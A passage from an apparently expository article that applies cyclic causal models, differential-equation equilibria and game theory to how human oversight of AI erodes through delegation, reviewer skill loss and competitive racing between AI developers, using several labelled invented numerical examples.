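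Delegation is a share of work, so it can't grow forever. Suppose it can move at most 20 in either direction from its starting level. With a gain of 1.1, the equations have three solutions: 20, −10 and −20. An organisation that begins at its starting level reaches 20 in quarter 23, while one that begins below −10, with matching skill and pressure, ends at −20. With these limits, the model is more realistic but no longer uniquely solvable, and the effect of the push depends on where the organisation began.

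The static equations can be inaccurate even when the system is stable. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes static SCMs as compressed representations of processes in time, and compression loses information about how the outside influences behave. The static equations assume that these influences stay fixed while the system settles. Ni shows that if they change every quarter instead, the variables generally have different variances and correlations from those the static equations give. With independent, equally variable influences, the static equations give delegation three times the variance it has in the quarterly process, even at the original, stable gain of 0.5.

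### Why d-separation can fail in a loop

D-separation, the rule for finding independences by checking for blocked paths, is the exception in the table of properties. In 1994 Spirtes found a nonlinear model with a loop for which the rule gives a wrong answer. Bongers and colleagues construct a small example in which two variables form a loop and outside factors determine how strongly each affects the other.

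Applied to oversight, with L for lost skill and u and v for the remaining outside influences, their equations are:

D = A × L + u

L = B × D + v

A is how readily an organisation hands over work that its reviewers can no longer check, and B is how fast its reviewers lose skill when they stop practising. Suppose A and B are independent, and each is either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The graph is A → D ⇄ L ← B, where D is delegation and L is lost skill. According to d-separation, A and B should also be independent among organisations with the same D and L.

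A and B are not independent among organisations where delegation and skill are both exactly at their starting levels, because a high A makes a high B less likely. Half of those with A = 0 have B = 0.8, compared with only 26% of those with A = 0.8. When A and B are both high, the loop has a gain of 0.64 and amplifies every disturbance, so few such organisations are still at their starting levels.

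The mathematical reason is the correction to the product rule, 1 − A × B, which links the two factors because it depends on both together. In a linear model, the correction is the same number for every organisation, so it creates no link. This is why d-separation generally holds for linear loops, as Spirtes also proved.

Pearl and Dechter announced in 1996 that d-separation holds for loops of discrete variables, but Neal published a counterexample in 2000. Forré and Mooij (2017), in *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, repaired the theorem by requiring that the equations for any variable and everything upstream of it, taken together, have exactly one solution. Simple models satisfy this condition, so a modeller can still use d-separation in a simple model that describes delegation and skill as "high" or "low".

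### Separation that works with loops

For other models, Forré and Mooij introduced a more cautious rule called sigma-separation. It first groups the variables into strongly connected components, which are sets in which you can get from any variable to any other by following the arrows. Delegation, skill and competitive pressure form one such component. A variable outside all loops is its own component.

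Sigma-separation treats colliders as d-separation does, but it differs on chains and forks. In a DAG, observing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. Under sigma-separation, observing it blocks the path only if at least one of its outgoing arrows on the path leads to a different component. *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) calls the variable "unblockable" if all of those arrows stay inside its own component.

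The rule comes from replacing each loop with its solution. If a loop's equations have exactly one solution, a modeller can write each variable in the loop as a function of causes outside it. This gives an acyclic model with the same observed distribution, and d-separation in that model is equivalent to sigma-separation in the original graph.

Under sigma-separation, conditioning can therefore never separate two variables in the same loop. Suppose delegation reduces practice, less practice lowers skill, lower skill makes reviewers catch fewer errors, and fewer reported errors encourage more delegation. D-separation implies that delegation and skill are independent among organisations with the same levels of practice and error-catching. Sigma-separation doesn't imply this, because every path between delegation and skill stays inside the loop. If the relationships are nonlinear, an analyst who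 controls for practice and error-catching may still find an association between delegation and skill, and this association wouldn't be evidence of a missing arrow.

Some testable predictions remain. If delegation is the only direct cause of incidents, and incidents affect nothing in the loop, then skill should not help predict incidents once delegation is known. Observing delegation blocks the path because its arrow to incidents leaves the loop. If a study found that skill still helped predict incidents, that would suggest skill affects them directly, for example if weak reviewers missed errors in the work they still checked. Setting delegation by intervention breaks both loops, so it can also separate variables that conditioning can't.

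Sigma-separation requires the equations of each loop to have exactly one solution. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) removes this requirement by introducing p-separation, a rule that works for any consistent model with loops whose variables have finitely many values. P-separation could help with yes-or-no models of oversight that have two possible outcomes, such as lasting vigilance and lasting neglect.

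### Can data reveal a loop?

Methods for learning causal graphs often start by testing which variables become independent after conditioning on others. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (2018) uses sigma-separation to extend this approach to nonlinear loops with hidden causes. Ni reports that a standard algorithm for acyclic graphs also works for simple models if the data contain no accidental independences and the sample isn't selected in a biased way. These methods can show which variables may cause others, but several graphs usually fit the result. For delegation, skill and pressure, they would find little more than that all three are connected, because conditioning can't make any two of them independent.

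Correlations contain too little information to solve the model, even if a researcher knows which arrows exist. The linear example has seven unknown numbers (four coefficients and the three variances of the outside influences), but data on three variables supply only six, three variances and three covariances. If the outside influences have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a larger sample can't supply the missing information, so many different loops fit the data equally well.

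Most recent results therefore assume that the outside influences are not Gaussian. In a linear model, researchers can then use the shape of the influences' distributions to recover the equations, but not which variable each equation determines. For example, S = −0.5 D plus an outside influence can be rewritten as D = −2 S plus an outside influence. In a DAG, only one assignment of equations to variables is possible because there are no loops. The three-variable example allows three assignments, and a researcher needs some other reason to choose between them.

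Stability can provide that reason. In a loop of two variables, exchanging the equations turns a gain of 0.3 into 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so only one version is stable. Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, use this to identify a unique graph even when hidden causes affect several variables. They assume that the system is linear and stable, that the hidden causes are Gaussian while the other outside influences are not, and that no two loops share a variable. They justify Gaussian hidden causes by treating each as the sum of many small factors, which would be a poor description of one manager's decision to cut costs.

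Their theorem doesn't cover the running example, because both loops pass through delegation. Only the true assignment is stable with these invented numbers, but a researcher couldn't rely on that in advance. Assuming stability also excludes runaway erosion. If delegation grows without limit, organisations never settle, and their data don't follow the static equations these methods use.

Ni reviews two results from 2025 that use instruments, which are outside causes known to affect only one variable directly. The first can solve models whose loops share variables if every loop contains a variable with its own instrument. In the example, one instrument for delegation would be enough, because delegation belongs to both loops. The price of an AI tool might serve as that instrument if it affects skill and competitive pressure only through delegation. This seems doubtful for competitive pressure,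 since rivals can usually buy the same tool. The result also assumes non-Gaussian influences and no hidden common causes.

The second result, by Sarkar and colleagues, allows Gaussian influences and hidden common causes but requires an instrument for every variable. Researchers would also need something that changes only skill, such as a randomly assigned training budget, and something else that changes only competitive pressure.

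All these results concern linear models. Ni describes a theorem for nonlinear loops of two variables, but it doesn't in general extend to larger systems. Ni also lists the combination of discrete data, feedback and hidden causes as a topic for future research. Oversight records often have this form, for example when they show whether a reviewer approved an output but not how much pressure the reviewer was under.

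### How many samples does it take?

Oh and colleagues prove the first lower bounds on the number of samples needed for a more modest task. They ask only which variables share a loop and which arrows run between loops, and ignore the arrows inside each loop. Their model is linear, with independent outside influences of which at most one is Gaussian. For p variables, a largest loop group of s variables and at most d outside causes per group, the required number grows in the worst case at least in proportion to

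s × log(ep/s) + d × log(ep/d)

where e is about 2.718. The number of variables matters only through its logarithm, while larger loops and more outside causes raise the cost almost proportionally. Under further conditions, an algorithm by Oh and colleagues needs a number of samples that grows in the same way.

In simulations with 50 variables, this algorithm recovered the correct groups and arrows in all 20 trials with 384 to 768 samples, depending on the loops and outside causes. Two of the comparison methods never succeeded at any sample size tested. But the simulated data satisfied the algorithm's assumptions and contained no hidden common causes. Weak loops are also harder to find. As the effects in a loop of two variables shrink towards zero, the data increasingly resemble data from two unconnected variables, so no fixed sample size is enough for every loop.

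In the running example, performing this task perfectly would put delegation, skill and pressure in a single group. This would confirm that a loop exists, which nobody has yet done for oversight. It wouldn't reveal the loop gain, which determines whether and where erosion settles.

Oversight data fall far short even of this. A sample here means one independent observation of a settled system. Reviewers in the same organisation face the same competitive pressure, so a study of the competition loop needs many organisations. Repeated quarterly records from one organisation are not independent either. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies together covered only seven centres. A study of several hundred comparable organisations, with reviewer skill measured in all of them, would be very large.

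Experiments are a better way to estimate the strengths of the arrows. Ni cites a 2012 result by Hyttinen and colleagues showing that linear loops with hidden causes can be recovered from enough known interventions. In the example, three experiments would be enough, each setting one variable and measuring the other two after the system settles. Setting delegation directly gives its effects on skill (−0.5) and pressure (0.4). Setting skill changes delegation by −0.75 per unit instead of −0.6, because the competition loop amplifies the change. Setting pressure changes delegation by about 0.71 per unit instead of 0.5, because the skill loop amplifies that change. A researcher can then solve for the original coefficients, −0.6 and 0.5.

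A retraining experiment on a few reviewers would probably end before rivals responded, so it would give a figure closer to −0.6. Researchers would need to know which of the two effects they had measured before putting the figure into the equations.

Small experiments would still leave a wide range of predictions. Suppose the other coefficients are known exactly, but the effect of lost skill on delegation could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2. The loop gain then lies between 0.35 and 0.8, and the same AI tool could raise delegation by anywhere from about 1.5 to 5. If the upper limit were 1.6 or more, we couldn't tell from the data whether delegation settles.

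## What is lost when a loop is described only by where it settles?

The static equations of a cyclic SCM describe where a loop settles but not the path it takes to get there. In the invented example of delegation (D), reviewer skill (S) and competitive pressure (C), this omits little more than the timing, because a lasting push of 1 takes delegation to 2 from any starting point. Other loops have several equilibria, and where they settle depends on the starting point or on temporary events along the way. This path dependence matters for oversight because a short lapse might correct itself in one system and become permanent in another.

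### From rates of change to static equations

A differential equation gives the rate at which a variable is changing, calculated from the current values of the variables. In continuous time, the example becomes:

Rate of change of D = 0.5 C − 0.6 S + push − D

Rate of change of S = −0.5 D − S

Rate of change of C = 0.4 D − C

Each variable moves towards the value that its causes imply, and slows down as it gets closer. At equilibrium, all three rates are zero. Moving the last term of each line to the other side then gives the cyclic SCM of the previous section.

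Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, worked out when this step is valid. Each zero-rate equation must keep the label of the variable whose rate it came from, because an intervention on a variable replaces the equation with that label. The labels are easy to lose once every left-hand side is zero. Suppose the push is 1 and the organisation permanently restores its reviewers' skill, S, to the starting level. Replacing the equation labelled S gives the correct delegation, 1.25, but replacing the equation for competitive pressure by mistake would give 0.

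The derivation also shows why a causal graph can contain loops even though causes come before their effects. Mooij and colleagues point out that a variable need not be a measurement at a particular time, so the arrows can describe how holding one variable fixed changes where another settles. A loop between delegation and skill then means that skill settles lower if somebody holds delegation higher, and that delegation settles higher if somebody holds skill lower.

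Many different processes lead to the same static equations. Suppose skill changes a hundred times more slowly than the other two variables. After the push, delegation first levels off near 1.25, where it would stay if skill never fell, and then rises slowly to 2 as skill erodes. An observer who looked during the long pause near 1.25 could easily think the system had settled. The static equations don't show this pause, because they don't depend on how fast each variable changes.

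### One equilibrium, reached from every start

The step from rates to static equations is safe under a strong condition. The system must have exactly one equilibrium and approach it from every starting point, both before and after any intervention that the model is supposed to predict. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under this condition, intervening on the differential equations and waiting for the system to settle gives the same answer as setting the rates to zero first and then replacing an equation. The invented example meets the condition whichever variables someone holds fixed.

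In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, the populations may never settle. The model's static equations have two solutions, one with no animals and one with a constant number of each species. If both species are present in any other numbers, their populations rise and fall around the second solution forever without reaching it. If rangers hold the number of wolves fixed, the rabbits die out when there are too many wolves and multiply without limit when there are too few. With exactly the right number of wolves, the rabbit population stays at its starting size, which the equilibrium equations cannot determine.

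The theorem also covers only interventions that begin at the start, last forever and hold a variable at one constant value. A law that permanently caps delegation has this form, but a six-month training programme doesn't.

### When skill and reliance change together

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi model a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some of them alone and hands the rest to AI. The learner's skill s runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. The share of tasks delegated, p, also runs from 0 to 1, and a is the AI's skill on the same scale as the learner's. The two equations are:

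Rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

Rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

- **(1 − p)(1 − s)** is learning through practice. It grows with the share of tasks that the learner does alone, and with the distance from perfect skill, because people learn from their errors.
- **Δps** is the loss of skill through disuse. It grows with delegation and with the amount of skill there is to lose. Δ is the decay strength.
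- **(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²** compares the learner's expected error with the AI's. If the AI does better, the learner delegates more, and if the learner does better, delegation falls.
- **κ** sets how fast reliance responds to this comparison.
- **s(1 − s) and p(1 − p)** slow the changes near 0 and 1, which keeps both variables in range. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical reasons and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

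The learner in this model bases delegation only on which method currently gives better work. The damage comes from ignoring the effect on future skill, not from laziness or mistakes.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay strength is 2. The system then has two stable equilibria. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything. There is also an unstable equilibrium at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3, where practice and disuse exactly cancel and the learner is exactly as good as the AI. (The two remaining corners, no skill with no delegation and full skill with full delegation, are equilibria too, but the system moves away from them after any small disturbance.)

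Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve through the unstable equilibrium divides the starting points. Learners who begin above the curve, with more delegation, end with no skill, and those who begin below it end with full skill. Two learners who both start at skill 0.5 therefore reach opposite outcomes if one delegates 30% of tasks and the other 37%. At 30%, practice slightly outweighs disuse, so skill rises above the AI's. Delegation then falls, which leaves more practice and raises skill further. At 37%, disuse slightly outweighs practice, so skill falls below the AI's, delegation rises, and the learner practices even less.

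The loop is essential to this result. If a teacher fixes the share of delegated tasks, skill has only one stable equilibrium, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). Fixing delegation at 0.5 gives a skill of 1/3, whether the learner began as a novice or an expert. The two learners at 30% and 37% would also end up close together:

| Delegation at the start | Final skill if delegation stays fixed | Final skill if delegation responds to performance |
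|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.37 | 0.46 | 0 |

*Both learners start at skill 0.5. AI skill is 0.5 and decay strength is 2.*

A DAG with one arrow from delegation to skill would give the middle column. Those values would be right for a school that enforces a quota but badly wrong for one that lets students decide how much to delegate.

Setting the rates to zero also removes κ, the speed at which reliance responds, since any multiple of zero is zero. In the linear example, speeds affect only when the system settles, but here they also affect where it settles. The equilibria are the same whether κ is 3, Huang and Vishnoi's default, or 0.3, yet a learner who starts at skill 0.3 and delegates 20% of tasks ends up in a different place in each case. With κ = 3, the learner loses all skill because delegation rises before practice has had time to build skill. With κ = 0.3, the learner passes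 the AI's level while still delegating less than a quarter of the work, and goes on to reach full skill.

### A temporary programme with a permanent effect

Without intervention, the learner at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.37 will lose all skill. Suppose a short training course raises skill to 0.6 and then ends. With κ at 3, this is enough to prevent the loss. Skill slips a little at first, because the learner still delegates too much to maintain it. But the learner is now better than the AI, so delegation falls below 1/3 before skill drops back to 0.5. From there the loop leads to full skill without a second course.

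The same course fails if it comes too late. By the time skill has fallen to 0.4, delegation has risen above 0.37. The course then brings skill back only to 0.5, so the learner is still above the dividing curve and the decline resumes. A temporary change can do permanent harm in the same way. If a free trial of an AI tool leads the learner who delegated 30% to delegate 37%, and the new habit outlasts the trial, that learner goes on to lose the skill.

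A model that consists only of equilibria cannot represent any of this. The training course changes no equation, so the static equations have the same solutions before and after it. The intervention do(s = 0.6) describes a school that keeps skill at 0.6 forever, and it would give the same answer for an early course as for a late one. To predict the course's effect, a modeller needs the state of the system when the course ends and the equations for how that state changes afterwards.

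In the linear example of delegation, skill and pressure, the effects of a push lasting one quarter and of one-off retraining both fade to nothing. They fade because the equations are linear and the loop gain is stable, and nobody has shown that real oversight behaves this way. A policymaker who uses such a model has already assumed that no temporary measure can have a lasting effect, good or bad.

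### What better AI does to the dividing curve

As AI gets better, the dividing curve moves down, so a learner has to delegate less to stay on the safe side. When AI skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the unstable equilibrium moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 1/9. A learner with skill 0.5 who delegates 30% of the work was safe with the weaker AI but loses all skill with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any learner who starts with less than perfect skill and delegates at least some work, the curve passes through the starting point at some level of AI skill. With a perfect AI, every such learner ends up delegating all the work.

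If the AI improves while the learner is learning, the curve moves too. Someone who is safe today can end up on the wrong side of it without changing any habit. An analysis that holds AI skill constant at today's level would count this person as safe.

The harm may also stay hidden for a long time. Huang and Vishnoi compare two identical learners who start out worse than an AI, only one of whom can use it. Delegation can improve that learner's work at first, but the work always eventually becomes worse than the other learner's and stays worse. In their simulations, a better AI can delay this point considerably. A trial that measures work quality and stops early would then favour AI most strongly where the risk of losing skill is greatest.

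This last theorem assumes that a learner without AI always reaches perfect skill, and so eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. That assumption is hard to accept for current AI. If human skill had a ceiling below the AI's level, then under the second equation delegation would rise from every starting point, and the high-skill equilibrium would disappear. Both equilibria are possible only for tasks where a well-trained person can still beat the AI, or where something other than performance keeps people practising.

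Huang and Vishnoi consider such a counterweight, a penalty that the learner attaches to delegating. It affects reliance in the same way as making the AI worse. A penalty of 0.21 per delegated task, in the same units as the squared error, makes an AI of skill 0.8 as attractive as one of skill 0.5, which moves the curve back to where it was.

### Does this apply to people who oversee AI?

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, so the threshold of 1/3 is not an estimate for any real group of people. Their model is also about learners, so applying it to reviewers of AI requires a further assumption.

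The assumption is weakest where the model depends on accurate feedback. In the model, an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, grades every piece of work, and the learner's reliance follows the grades. But people who review AI are often the evaluators themselves, and each error they miss makes the AI appear better than it is. In a variant where reliance follows the AI's perceived skill, overestimating the AI causes more starting points to lead to no skill. Reviewers whose skills are declining would probably overestimate it more and more, so the real loop could be stronger than the modeled one.

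Other differences improve the outlook. In the main model, people learn nothing from a delegated task, but checking an AI's work carefully may itself be practice. When Huang and Vishnoi add learning from the AI's output, the bad equilibrium improves but remains. With a learning strength of 1, AI skill of 0.5 and decay strength of 2, skill settles at 1/6 instead of 0. Experts might also keep some basic level of skill however little they practise, and another version of the model allows for this. Two stable equilibria also appear in simulations with random noise and with two separate skills, so the pattern doesn't depend on one exact formula. But all the variants assume that reliance follows relative performance, whereas in many organisations a manager sets it to save money.

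To test the model, Huang and Vishnoi propose recording how much people delegate over many rounds of similar tasks, and measuring their skill on randomly chosen tasks that they must do without AI. The tasks are chosen at random because those that people choose to do alone may be the easy ones. Researchers would then fit the equations, calculate the dividing curve, and check whether people on opposite sides of it move apart. Steady decline alone, such as the drop in the Polish colonoscopy study, doesn't distinguish this model from one with a single low equilibrium.

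### Can an SCM represent several equilibria?

*From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Bongers and Mooij, 2018) drops the requirement of a single equilibrium. It also allows the starting point, the coefficients and the outside influences to be random, as long as the outside influences settle down in the long run. If such a system settles, it settles at a solution of the SCM that comes from setting the rates of change to zero. The SCM may have other solutions, including unstable equilibria, and it contains no information about which one the system will reach. For the learner, the solutions include the two stable outcomes and also skill 0.5 with delegation 1/3, where no real person would stay.

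*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves that the starting point cannot always be added to the SCM to remedy this. Its example is a common chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to a raw material, turns it into a product and is then free to bind again. Raw material flows in at a constant rate and the product flows out. Each enzyme molecule is either free or bound, and the total number of enzyme molecules never changes.

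A review desk can work in the same way. Suppose 10 AI decisions arrive for review each day and a busy reviewer finishes one a day, so that 10 reviewers are busy once the desk has settled. Free reviewers pick up cases at a daily rate of 0.5 × waiting cases × free reviewers. A desk that began with 12 reviewers then settles with 2 free and 10 cases waiting, while one that began with 15 settles with 5 free and 4 cases waiting. Both outcomes solve the same static equations, because the headcount doesn't appear in any of the rates.

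The proof uses interventions on three of the four quantities at a time. If an intervention fixes the numbers of waiting cases, busy reviewers and finished cases, the number of free reviewers settles at a value that depends only on those three. This gives the structural equation for free reviewers, and the same method gives the other three. None of the four equations contains the headcount. Any SCM with these four variables that predicts the interventions correctly therefore has many solutions and does not determine which one is right.

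Adding the equation "free reviewers = headcount − busy reviewers" to the model gives the right forecast if nobody intervenes. But the equation fails if a manager keeps the number of busy reviewers constant by bringing in or sending away staff, because the headcount then changes. In an SCM, only an intervention on free reviewers removes their equation, so it wrongly stays in force when the manager intervenes on busy reviewers.

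Blom and colleagues therefore introduce causal constraints models, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. In one of their examples, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price. For the review desk, the headcount equation would hold unless somebody intervenes on the free or busy reviewers. They prove that such a model can always describe where a system settles and how that depends on the starting point, provided the differential equations have one solution for each starting point. It can also show that a system never settles.

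The guarantee is of limited use because the model in the proof is close to a lookup table. It has one entry for every set of variables that someone might fix, and each entry gives the final state for each start. Filling in the table requires solving the differential equations. The chemical reaction has a shorter model because its total amount of enzyme is constant, but the learner's equations have no such constant. Their table would have to include the dividing curve, for which Huang and Vishnoi give only an approximate formula. Causal constraints models also had no graph when Blom and colleagues proposed them, so a reader couldn't use one to tell which variables are independent.

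A static SCM with several solutions is still useful for some questions. In the chemical reaction, Bongers and Mooij read from the graph that changing the raw material has no effect on the product when the number of busy enzyme molecules is fixed. Their simulations confirm this for every starting point. At the review desk, a longer queue likewise doesn't produce more finished reviews if the number of busy reviewers stays the same.

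### Settling first or intervening first

Researchers often don't have the differential equations, so they collect data from organisations that have already settled, infer a causal graph and use it to predict the effects of interventions. The usual practice is to find the equilibrium model and then intervene on it. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) proves that this can give a different answer from intervening on the changing system and then finding the new equilibrium. The second order is correct because a real intervention disturbs the system, which then has to settle again.

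An invented organisation delegates more work to AI whenever its reviewers' recorded missed errors are below 5 per thousand decisions, and less whenever they are above 5. Missed errors per thousand equal 20 × delegation × (1 − skill), where delegation and skill are both between 0 and 1 and the training budget determines skill. If skill is 0.5, delegation settles at 0.5. If skill is 0.75, delegation settles at 1, so all the work goes to AI, but missed errors are still 5 per thousand.

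Delegation causes errors in such organisations, but a researcher who studied many of them after they had settled would find the same error rate at every level of delegation and would naturally conclude otherwise. If a regulator capped delegation at 0.25 in the organisation with skill of 0.5, missed errors would fall to 2.5. The equilibrium data don't show this effect because the organisation's own rule keeps cancelling it.

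Some interventions leave no equilibrium. Dash's example is a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston on top. When the piston is at rest, the upward force of the gas equals the downward force of the weight. If somebody could hold the upward force at any other value, the piston would never come to rest, because the force could no longer adjust to balance the weight. Similarly, an equilibrium model of the organisation does not show that if staff under-report missed errors so that the recorded number is always 4, delegation keeps rising until there is nothing left to delegate.

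All the models in which Dash shows this kind of instability contain feedback, though Dash does not prove that feedback is necessary or sufficient for the two orders to disagree. In simulations of such systems, graphs learned from equilibrium data failed to predict the effects of interventions. A simulated filling bathtub had four correct equilibrium graphs, depending on how long the observer waited before measuring.

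This doesn't contradict the theorem of Mooij and colleagues. Their conditions require each variable to settle when all its causes are held constant, which can only happen if its rate of change depends on its own current value. In the linear example, each rate does, because it contains a term that pulls the variable back. In the organisation with the error target, the rate of change of delegation depends only on recorded errors, so delegation never settles if recorded errors are held at 4. A modeller can check each variable in the loop by asking whether it would stop changing if all its causes were held constant.

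Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes that equilibrium models are therefore inadequate. Some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody fixes a certain variable and one for when they let it vary. The second model gives wrong predictions about fixing that variable, but Weinberger sees no reason to consider it worse than the first. In the invented organisation, anyone planning a training programme would need the equilibrium model, which correctly predicts that better training will not reduce errors as long as the rule is in force, because the organisation will respond by delegating more.

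Weinberger's point seems right, but it means that anyone who presents a graph of oversight erosion based on equilibrium data should state which variables people are leaving free to adjust. A regulator who wants to override the organisation's rule needs a different graph from a manager who wants to keep it, and the same data from settled organisations could serve the manager well but mislead the regulator.

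### Is human oversight an unstable equilibrium?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the current arrangement, where people check what AI agents produce, a "dynamically unstable" equilibrium. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. This widens the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

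Two further processes reduce the supply of people who can check AI's work. In the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate the entry-level work through which people develop expert judgement, so there will be fewer experts later, when their oversight is worth more. In the "Codifier's Curse", today's experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. As verification becomes scarcer, firms can profit from deploying AI without it, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since the systems may share blind spots.

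The Missing Junior Loop fits the early findings on junior hiring that Fan cites, but the learner model leaves it out. In this loop, skill would be lost as reviewers retire, over decades instead of months, and tests of current reviewers would not detect the loss.

"Unstable" has a narrower meaning in the mathematics. The learner's unstable equilibrium is a balance point from which a small disturbance in either direction grows. If human oversight were like this, a small push towards more checking would be enough to start a lasting improvement. Catalini and colleagues instead describe a steady pressure in one direction, caused by costs that keep changing. This is closer to the case of a learner who starts on the safe side of the dividing curve, which then moves past them as AI improves.

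A single well-timed effort can rescue a system near a balance point, whereas a system under steady pressure needs effort for as long as the pressure lasts. Catalini and colleagues recommend continuing effort, with verification capacity growing as fast as AI capability. This advice fits the argument, even though the word "unstable" suggests a system near a balance point.

They also describe two possible futures. In the "Hollow Economy", output grows while people lose control over what it is for, and in the "Augmented Economy", verification keeps up. AI could help bring about the second by training new experts through simulated practice instead of entry-level jobs. These futures would be two stable equilibria, like the learner's, only if a society could maintain its verification capacity without further intervention once it had built it up. If the capacity would decay once the special investment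 stopped, there is only one stable equilibrium, and the investment delays the decline only for as long as it continues.

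## Can competition between AI developers be modelled as an equilibrium?

In the invented example, the equation C = 0.4 D stands for everything that rivals do in response to one organisation's delegation. But each rival makes its own decisions and responds to the others. Game theory describes such situations with the Nash equilibrium. The equilibria of the previous section are states in which nothing is changing, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, although all of them might gain by changing together.

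### Two firms choosing how carefully to check

Suppose two firms each choose between thorough and reduced oversight of their AI systems. The table gives one firm's payoff, which depends on both firms' choices.

| | Rival is thorough | Rival has reduced oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is thorough | 3 | 0 |
| Firm reduces oversight | 4 or 2 | 1 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

If the payoff for being the only firm to reduce oversight is 4, each firm does better by reducing oversight, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival stays thorough, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival has cut back. The only equilibrium is for both to reduce oversight and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both stayed thorough. A promise to stay thorough doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

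If reducing oversight alone pays only 2, a firm with a thorough rival should stay thorough. Both firms being thorough is then an equilibrium. But so is both having reduced oversight, because a firm that became thorough alone would go from 1 to 0. We can't tell from the payoffs which of the two will occur. (In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses at random with equal probability. It is fragile, since a firm that thinks its rival slightly more likely than not to be thorough should be thorough too.)

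A temporary fine of 1.5 for reduced oversight would make both firms thorough in either case. When the fine ends, the firms will cut back if doing so alone earns 4, but have no reason to if it earns only 2.

The running example can also be modelled as a game between two identical firms that keep reviewer skill at its starting level and both get the cheaper AI tool. Each firm's best level of delegation is 1, because of the tool, plus 0.2 for every unit its rival delegates. The firms' choices are best responses to each other only when both delegate 1.25. Delegation settles at the same level in the cyclic model when competition is the only loop. In the game, however, the 0.2 follows from what the firms earn, so a law that changes their earnings could also change the 0.2.

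### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four main quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that ability matters more than willingness to take risks.
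- **s** is the team's level of safety, which it chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds another team's success.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster.

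Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the team expects s instead of s(1 − e). But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

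s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the result is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's precautions matter, while the advantage of cutting safety stays the same. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team therefore takes the most risk when the race is close. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the equilibrium levels of safety, for an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

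| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. Teams that don't know where they stand all take the same precautions, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Adding teams generally increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

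*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that danger increases with the number of competitors. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. This result is stronger than the one in the two-firm example, where each firm still earns something from the outcome that neither prefers.

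Both models explain how a developer can call the race dangerous and still continue, but they explain less about how safety declines. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others, but their equations, like those of a static SCM, give only the end result of that process.

### Where does the loop go in the graph?

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines Nash equilibrium with causal graphs. A causal game represents chance events, decisions and payoffs in an ordinary DAG. In the two-firm example, each firm's oversight decision has arrows to both firms' profits. No arrow connects the two decisions, because neither firm sees the other's before making its own.

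The mutual dependence appears in a second layer, which contains a decision rule for each decision. A decision rule gives the probability of each option, given what the decision-maker knows at the time. The best rule for one firm depends on the other firm's rule, so the arrows between the rules can form a loop. An equilibrium condition resolves the loop, for example by requiring each rule to be a best response to the other. Once the rules are fixed, the events form a Bayesian network and the product rule applies again.

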